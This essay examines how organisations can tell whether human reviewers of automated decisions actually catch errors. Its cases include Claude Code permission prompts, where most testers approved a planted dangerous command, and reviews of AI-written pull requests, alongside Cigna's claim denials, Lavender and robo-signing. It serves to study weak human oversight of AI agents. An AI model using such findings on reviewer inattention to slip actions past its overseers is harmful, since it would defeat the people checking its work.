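The reference reviewer, with q = 5%, H = 60% and F = 10%, objects to 3% plus 9.5% of the queue, so the agreement rate is 87.5%. The log records only that rate, and many combinations of q, H and F produce the same one. Here are three invented reviewers who all approve 97% of 1,000 benefit decisions.

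| Reviewer | Error base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, checking a good system | 3% | 80% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Objects at random to 3% of items | 10% | 3% | 3% | 97 |
| Objects only to trivial faults | 8% | 38% | 0% | 50 |

The last reviewer's queue contains 30 decisions with a misspelled name and 50 with a wrong amount of money. The reviewer sends back all 30 with misspellings and approves all 50 with wrong amounts. Every objection is justified, but the review doesn't help the people who receive the wrong amount.

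The agreement rate becomes more useful once an audit has measured the error base rate. A reviewer who objects to 3% of items cannot have caught errors in more than 3% of them. If 10% of the items were wrong, the hit rate is at most 30%, and the reviewer approved at least 70 errors per 1,000 items. If 1% were wrong, the same agreement rate sets no limit on the hit rate.

### The exact test for default approval

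Default approval means that approval no longer depends on whether the item is right. If a reviewer objects to a share H of wrong items and a share F of right ones, this happens exactly when H = F. Both rates are zero for a reviewer who never objects, and they are also equal for one who objects at random.

A reviewer with a high criterion for objecting can have an even higher agreement rate without approving by default. The best reviewer in the earlier cost example approved 99% of the queue but was 30 times as likely to object to a wrong decision as to a right one. The random objector in the table approves a smaller share, but its reviews add no information.

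The test detects only a complete collapse. Suppose the reference reviewer reads one file in ten and approves the other nine unread. The hit rate falls to 6% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, so H is still six times F. An organisation therefore needs to know the size of the hit rate as well as whether it exceeds the false-alarm rate. It needs to know both for each important kind of error, since the reviewer who catches every misspelling has a hit rate of zero on wrong amounts.

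### Permission prompts in a coding tool

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives both an agreement rate and the results of a planted-error test. In Claude Code, a tool made by the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes and runs software and can ask the user's permission before each command. Users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't support Anthropic's interpretation that many people click through by reflex, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

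The planted-error test is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. They stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If dangerous commands are rare in ordinary use, nearly all of the 3% of prompts that users reject are for safe commands, so 3% can be used as an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

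| When the dangerous command appeared | Hit rate | d′ | How much an approval lowers the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 0.9 | 14% |
| All sessions | 13.6% | 0.8 | 11% |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.2 | 2% |

By this estimate, the testers were approving commands almost by default late in a session, so an approval gave the organisation almost no information about the command.

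The estimate is rough because it combines two groups. Claude Code's users work on their own projects and can lose their files, while the testers worked in a study environment. Some testers may have approved the command because they thought it could do no harm there. Users may also have had good reasons for many refusals, in which case the false-alarm rate is below 3% and d′ is higher. Testers who finished 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the figures when it replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check. Even so, 86% is a large share of people to approve a command meant to look dangerous.

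Yan's experiment with a simulated day avoids the problem of combining groups, because the 60% hit rate and 6% false-alarm rate come from the same 34 people. They approved 73% of the actions, because 7 of the 18 went beyond the assigned tasks. If only 1% of actions had gone beyond them, people with the same two rates would have approved 94%.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval and 3% of single commands. A plan contains many choices, and objecting to any one of them is enough to reject it, so the gap does not prove that people read plans more carefully. If users objected to each choice 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 independent choices.

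The agreement rate also leaves out everything people approve in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If users silence the prompts they find most routine, a larger share of the remaining prompts should contain errors, and the agreement rate could fall even as people review less overall.

People's own accounts suggest more careful review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use such agents in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. If Anthropic's testers had reviewed as these respondents said they do, far more than 13.6% should have stopped the command. The groups differ, but people may also overestimate their care or read a command without recognising the danger.

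A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and it is sensible to spend less effort on harmless ones. Salerno and colleagues also cite an earlier approval rate of 93% in Claude Code. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become less attentive, that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or that the tool now requires approval for different commands.

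A feeling of control is also a poor substitute for a measured hit rate. People in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling a high degree of control, but those who wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unauthorised activity than those who approved each action.

### Reviewers who approve more with experience

A change in one reviewer's agreement rate may seem more informative than its level, because it removes differences between people. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. Pull requests are proposed code changes that others can inspect before anyone adds them to a program. The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of work on public projects.

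The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments attached to particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yet the median delay before a review more than tripled, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This delay is measured from the submission of the code to the review, so it includes waiting time and doesn't show how long anyone read the code.

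The approval rates are low because most reviews contained only comments, without approving the code or asking for changes. Among the rest, the share of approvals rose from 71% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 88% in the last. The next table gives two explanations for that rise, with invented hit and false-alarm rates.

| Period and explanation | Error base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approvals among clear verdicts |
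|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 32% | 80% | 5% | 71% |
| Last tenth, if the code improved | 9% | 80% | 5% | 88% |
| Last tenth, if reviewers became careless | 32% | 26% | 5% | 88% |

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not determine whether the reviewers' growing trust was justified. If the code improved, the trust was justified and the reviewers were working as well as before. If it didn't, they had habituated, meaning that they reacted less to the same faults after seeing many similar items, and would have gone from missing a fifth of the errors to missing three-quarters.

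They favour habituation, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to write fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument is weak, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the best checking time falls as errors become rarer. Part of the pattern may also come from how people record their reviews, since someone who starts recording a plain approval instead of a comment raises their approval rate and lowers their number of comments.

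Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did. That counts against a general improvement in the agents, which should have affected new and experienced reviewers at the same time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those.

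Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one reviewer has approved a long run of items. Someone who approves 97% of items has about a 5% chance of approving all of the next 100, whether or not they read them. Over several months of steady work, most such reviewers will have a run that long. The rule would mostly flag people who review good work or a lot of work.

### A company where review thinned out

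An approval record can also stay almost unchanged while the review behind it shrinks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

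The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Human approvals without comment stayed at about 50% of all pull requests, so they grew from a little over half of the human-reviewed ones to nearly three-quarters. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and handled the extra work by approving more pull requests without comment.

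The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, so someone who looked only at that share would have missed all this. An approval without comments also doesn't prove that the reviewer left the file unread, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write.

The company did not reverse a larger share of accepted changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost human comments had rarely prevented serious errors, or perhaps the automated reviewers caught the same errors. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. Their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a gradual one.

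Averages over many people can also mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. If so, a rule aimed at every reviewer would not address the cause.

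### Officials who rarely overrule a risk score

Governments also cite agreement rates for systems that estimate how dangerous a person is. Spanish police use VioGén to assess whether someone reported for violence against a partner is likely to attack again. An officer fills in a form, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, each with its own protective measures. The officer can choose another level and give reasons. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a 2018 book from Spain's Interior Ministry, officers agree with the automatic result about 95% of the time. That figure comes from a 2014 source, so it predates the version of the form that the book describes.

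The officer who reviews the risk level also answered the questions used to calculate it. An officer who thinks a woman is in great danger may resolve doubtful questions in a way that raises the score, and then agree with the resulting level. The log would record agreement, although the officer's judgment had determined the result. An officer who filled in the form carelessly and accepted whatever level appeared would leave the same record.

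Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi system when they consider temporary leave or parole. Professionals interview inmates and enter risk factors, the program calculates a risk level, and about 100 officials known as validators confirm or change it. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official estimates that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. The Eticas Foundation infers that people seem to accept the result by default in most cases, and Martínez Cristóbal attributes professionals' disregard for their own judgment with RisCanvi and another Spanish system to automation bias. Both may be right, but a 95% agreement rate doesn't establish either claim.

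An estimate of RisCanvi's errors bears on the question but may not settle it. According to a 2014 official report, RisCanvi rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. From the same data, an outside researcher found that 82% of its medium and high ratings went to people who did not reoffend. (AlgorithmWatch gives the 77% as the share of higher-risk inmates who reoffended, which would contradict the 82%.) These figures imply that about 11% of the inmates reoffended and that the rating did not match the outcome for 41%. Validators who changed only 5% of the ratings could have corrected at most one in eight of those mismatches.

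A forecast can be sound even when the event does not happen. If 20% of the inmates with a certain rating reoffend, a 20% estimate was right for the group, and the ratings of the other 80% were not errors that a validator should have caught. The validators also could not know who would reoffend, so to measure their hit rate, the prison service would first have to define a wrong rating by what the file showed at the time, such as an interview that contradicts a recorded risk factor.

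### Tests that separate review from default approval

Planting errors is the most direct test, because the organisation knows which items are wrong. How many it needs to plant depends on how good the reviewers are. The next table gives the number needed for about an 80% chance of showing that the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, assuming the false-alarm rate is known to be 3%.

| True hit rate | Planted errors needed |
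|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 13.6% | about 50 |
| 5% | about 670 |

A few planted errors can therefore show that a competent reviewer is paying attention, but measuring how competent the reviewer is takes more. About 100 planted errors measure the share a reviewer catches to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 measure it to within 5. To detect a fall from 60% to 40%, an organisation needs roughly 100 in each period. Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per person, so its test measures the group and can't identify which testers were careful. Planted errors should also be as subtle as real ones.

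An organisation can fully audit a random sample of approvals and another of objections instead of planting anything. Under default approval, the same share of items is wrong in both samples. For the reference reviewer, 24% of objections and 2.3% of approvals are of wrong items, and auditing about 50 files from each group would usually show the difference. Auditing only the objections would not be enough, because the share of wrong items among them means little without the share among approvals for comparison.

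A blind second review helps when a full audit is too expensive. A second reviewer judges a sample of the same files without seeing the first verdict or any machine recommendation. If both reviewers perform like the reference reviewer and make their mistakes independently, the second objects to 22% of the files the first objected to and 11% of the files the first approved. If the first reviewer objects at random, the second objects to 12.5% of the files in both groups. Telling these cases apart takes about 180 files from each group, because neither reviewer's verdict is as reliable as an audit.

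Looking at later reversals is an easier check. If the reviewer's objections contain information, appeals, corrections or accidents should be more common among the items that drew an objection. But an objection usually changes what happens. When a VioGén officer raises a woman's risk level, the police give her more protection, which may prevent the attack. The officer's good judgment would then look like a false alarm. The comparison works best for objections that a manager overruled, although managers tend to overrule the ones they find least convincing.

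Review times can show whether people had a chance to read. If a reviewer takes as long over a 500-word file as over a 3,000-word one, they probably aren't spending the time reading. Harder files should also take longer. To check this, an auditor can ask experienced staff to grade the difficulty of some files without seeing the logged times, then compare the grades with the times. If the harder files did take longer, that shows effort but not skill. Wen and colleagues, for example, misled people with well-argued wrong answers even though those people used all the time they had.

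An organisation should also count the approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the file, since the average review time can hide them. If a reviewer approves half of their 3,000-word files in 30 seconds each and spends 19.5 minutes on each of the others, the average is 10 minutes. A fast reader could manage that, but half of the files were approved largely unread. The count should leave out approvals that only required checking one figure or a signature.

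### Why kappa misleads when errors are rare

After a blind second review, auditors often summarise how well the two reviewers agree with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them objects:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the verdicts always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. It suits tasks where each category is reasonably common. Yan used a version of it to check whether three people had sorted 120 software tools the same way, by how sensitive the tools' data is and whom the tools affect. The result was 0.89.

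When errors are rare, kappa falls even if the reviewers are as good as before. The next table is for two independent reviewers, each with the reference hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Error base rate | Both give the same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 80.5% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.03 |

Each reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 at every base rate. The reviewers agree more often as errors become rarer, because they approve most of the correct files, but chance agreement rises even faster. At a base rate of 1%, most of their objections are false alarms, which seldom fall on the same file. An auditor who saw a kappa of 0.03 might wrongly conclude the reviewers were guessing.

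A high kappa can be equally misleading. If both reviewers object to every misspelled name and to nothing else, their kappa is 1, even though they approve every wrong amount in the queue.

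## Cases of sign-off in seconds, and what the law requires of review

When someone signs off a serious decision in seconds, critics often take the speed as proof that nobody reviewed it. This criticism drew wide attention to an American insurer's refusals to pay medical claims, Israeli air strikes in Gaza, and American home foreclosures. In each case, the time spent limits how much the reviewer can have read, but evidence of what the reviewer looked at is more revealing. The main laws on human review don't set a minimum time or require organisations to show that their reviewers can recognise errors.

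### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that care medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the software proposes a denial for one of the company's doctors to review and sign.

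In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared and how fast. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time. Three doctors denied about 121,000, 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months. If those are the same two months, the three account for nearly nine-tenths of the total, and the average mostly reflects how fast they worked.

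If the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, at most 12% of claims can have taken ten seconds or more, and at most 1% can have taken two minutes or more. Doctors may also have signed off on claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." At the average rate, a batch of 50 would take a minute, which would leave 50 seconds to look down the list before submitting it.

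A person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, too few to review a patient's file but perhaps enough to compare two codes. The software has already compared the codes, so repeating the comparison adds no information. A doctor could add information by noticing that a clinic had entered the wrong code, or that the patient had a condition the code left out. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. If so, the doctors could not have found most of these errors however long they took, and not seeing the records matters more than spending only 1.2 seconds.

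ProPublica's main example shows that a slower review can also go wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then found the test justified, seven months after the blood was taken. The second Cigna doctor agreed with the first even with information from the records, so the dispute was partly about when a test is necessary. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* criticises the choice of example, although its writer has little doubt that insurers deny claims they should pay.

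### Cigna's reply and the missing records

Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" for the controversy. In a longer reply, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different code, or appeal. This makes the system less harmful than some readers may have assumed, but it doesn't show how carefully Cigna's doctors review the other 6%.

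In May 2023, ProPublica listed four objections that Cigna had made to its report, none of which disputed the 1.2 seconds. Cigna's lawyers have since called the figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), but they don't give another. They say the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether services are medically necessary.

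The system's finances help explain the speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At $200 each, ordinary reviews of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials saved. Cigna had previously paid for the test without review, so the denials would save money only if each one cost less than about $135 to process.

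Cigna could settle most of the dispute with a log showing when each doctor opened and signed each claim, the size of each batch and what was on the screen. It would also need to count the proposed denials that doctors refused to sign, because ProPublica's totals count only denials and can't be used to calculate how often doctors agreed. Measuring how many denials were wrong would require auditing a random sample against the patients' records. Appeals are a poor substitute because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

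### The court case

Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case proceed. The members' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors had made the decisions, as the plans required. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

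The judge cited the 1.2-second figure only once, when discussing a California law that lets only licensed health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that a doctor who spends so little time on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. The ruling does not confirm the figure, because at that stage of a case a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true.

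Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Cigna had said so in a sworn statement, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. The documents may show how Cigna calculated its averages, but the court has not yet ruled on whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate.

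### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and potential targets for air strikes. He relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike.

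That figure is a recollection rather than an average from a log, so it doesn't show how much the time varied or how many officers worked this way. The officers said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice, because the armed groups had no women members. Twenty seconds may be plenty of time for that check.

Such a check cannot detect that the system has marked the wrong man. Suppose it marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. The check catches those 10 mistakes and leaves 90 among the remaining 990 targets. Its hit rate is 10% overall but zero for men, and listening to the voices for longer would not change that.

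The 10% error rate in this example comes from the same report. According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wider use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its selections and found about 90% correct. An officer who believed that figure and needed only 90% confidence would approve every target immediately, like the reviewer with a head start described earlier. But 90% is a very low standard when a mistake could kill someone who was not a fighter, along with people nearby.

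The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target. Another analyst may have studied the intelligence before the 20-second check, which would make that check the last of several. Or the rules may have required an independent examination that some officers skipped.

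Records of who examined each target, which intelligence they opened and how often they rejected the system's suggestion would help distinguish these possibilities. Showing whether the examinations caught errors would then require an independent audit of approved and rejected targets. The army has not published such records, and much of the underlying intelligence is presumably secret.

### Robo-signing

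In 2010, Americans learned that employees of large mortgage companies had been signing thousands of foreclosure documents without reading them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Many of the documents were affidavits, sworn statements that courts relied on when deciding whether a lender could take someone's home. The signer typically swore that they had personal knowledge of the facts.

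Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he worked 21 eight-hour days a month, he had at most about a minute for each, and presumably less because he had other work. In an earlier deposition, Erica Johnson-Seck of the lender IndyMac estimated that she spent no more than 30 seconds on each document.

A minute might be enough to check a few figures, and Stephan said he did check some. In a 2010 deposition in Maine, he agreed that when he signed certain affidavits he knew the figures, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign, but nothing else they contained. This testimony is stronger evidence than the time he took, because it showed that the affidavits' statements about his own knowledge were false even if every debt was correct.

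GMAC's parent company called the problem procedural and said the facts in the affidavits were accurate. Staff or lawyers had prepared the documents before they reached Stephan, so someone else may well have read the files. The documents could therefore have been mostly right even if his signature was worthless as a check.

In 2011, American bank regulators reported on about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage companies. They found that the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, but that the companies had serious weaknesses in how they prepared documents and that a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. These findings support the companies' claim that most of the debts were real, but they don't show that signers would have caught the exceptions by reading more.

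In 2012, five large mortgage companies reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. The companies agreed to base affidavits on a review of reliable records and not to pay staff for volume in a way that encouraged undue haste. The settlement set no minimum time per affidavit. Instead, an independent monitor oversaw tests of sampled files, with a permitted error rate of 5% in preparing affidavits about the amount owed. Unlike a log of signing times, these tests measured the quality of the finished documents.

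### European and British rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by adding a human signature. Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018 require meaningful oversight rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not specify how long the review must take.

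Courts can still examine how a review worked. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement had been more than symbolic. An organisation may therefore have to prove that a review was genuine, although the court did not ask for a hit rate. The EU's Court of Justice held that same year that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so adding a person at the end may not be enough.

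Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not set a minimum time for these two reviews or a number of false matches each reviewer must catch.

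These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that a new law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a system like Lavender. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but they do not specify a time either.

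Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement. The Act does not define how much involvement is enough, but it lets the government specify by regulation kinds of case that do or do not qualify. A minister could therefore declare that a batch approval, or a review shorter than a set time, is not meaningful.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes closer to addressing default approval. It warns in its AI guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. A high agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to make a decision solely automated. However, the regulator asks for evidence that reviewers made an effort rather than that they can tell correct outputs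 from incorrect ones.

### American rules on insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. If Cigna's doctors saw only codes, the same process would be hard to defend under this law, whether or not PxDx is an algorithm.

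California already limits how long an insurer may take to make these decisions, generally to five business days for routine requests and 30 days for care the patient has received, but it sets no minimum. SB 1120 also requires insurers to periodically review the software's performance, but not that of the doctors who check it.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The word "individually" appears to rule out signing 50 denials with one click, but an insurer could still have the director click 50 times. Without a minimum review time or a measured hit rate, a regulator would need other evidence that the director had not used independent judgment.

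### False assumptions about oversight

None of these rules guarantees that a review adds information. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why such reviews fail. It rejects the assumption that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises it. If that person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect still automated.

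The paper also argues that reviewers are not always free to disagree. Its example is a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people demands to repay welfare benefits, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued rather than the accuracy of those notices. More time per case would not have changed the Polish managers' restrictions or the Australian targets.

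The EDPS recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review" but gives no number, because the time needed depends on the decision. In its example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

The paper comes closer than the laws to calling for evidence of sensitivity. It defines effective oversight as having a real, positive effect on outcomes, and recommends regular external audits. It describes planted errors in airport screening, where software adds fictional threats to X-ray images and tells screeners which they caught or missed. It also proposes that institutions publish the results of tests of human oversight. But the EDPS states that the paper is not a legal interpretation, so it does not oblige anyone to run such tests.

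The paper's VioGén example is weaker because it relies only on an agreement rate. The paper cites the 95% rate as raising questions about the independence of Spanish police, but acknowledges that it may reflect trust in the tool.

### Should the law set a minimum time?

A minimum time would be easy to enforce, because an inspector could find violations from a log without knowing which decisions were wrong. It would also protect reviewers whose managers set impossible targets, and companies that review carefully from competitors that save money by clicking through batches.

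If the law had required two minutes for each medical denial, the 300,000 denials in ProPublica's report would have taken 10,000 hours instead of 100. Finishing them in two months would have required about 33 doctors working full time. Cigna would have had to hire more doctors, deny fewer claims or find another way to process them.

The cost of reviewing a claim might still be too low to discourage bad denials. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, compared with the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test. At that rate, a review would have to last 54 minutes to cost as much as the denial saved.

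The rule would also fail if reviewers lacked the right evidence. A doctor who sees only billing codes learns little more from them in two minutes than in two seconds. An officer who checks only whether a target is a man will approve the wrong man however long the delay. Reviewers can also wait for the timer to run out, as some people may have done in the experiments with forced delays. The organisation could then defend a worthless review with a log showing that it complied with the law.

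No single minimum review time suits every decision, since an expert can learn something from an image at a glance but needs minutes to read a long file. Separate minimums for each kind of decision would fit better, but regulators would need to measure how long each kind takes and update the minimums as software changes what reviewers see. A fixed minimum could also delay urgent help. Applying it only to decisions that harm someone, such as denials, would avoid much of that problem.

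Some very short reviews are legitimate. A committee might spend a day deciding that a treatment never helps people with a certain condition, and a doctor could then apply that decision to 50 identical claims in a minute. The committee has already made the judgment, so the doctor only has to check that each claim fits it. A rigid minimum review time would make the doctor repeat the committee's work for no benefit, although someone would still have to audit whether the claims were really identical.

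These objections count against a single minimum time for all decisions. Time limits would be better used to decide who has to prove that a review works. If the log shows that a reviewer signed off faster than anyone could have read the relevant material, the law could treat the decision as automated unless the organisation produced evidence to the contrary. That evidence could come from auditing approvals and objections or from testing whether reviewers catch planted errors. A doctor applying a sound rule to identical claims could pass such a test even if each review took only seconds. Leaving a file open for two minutes without reading it would avoid the presumption, but the doctor could still fail an audit.
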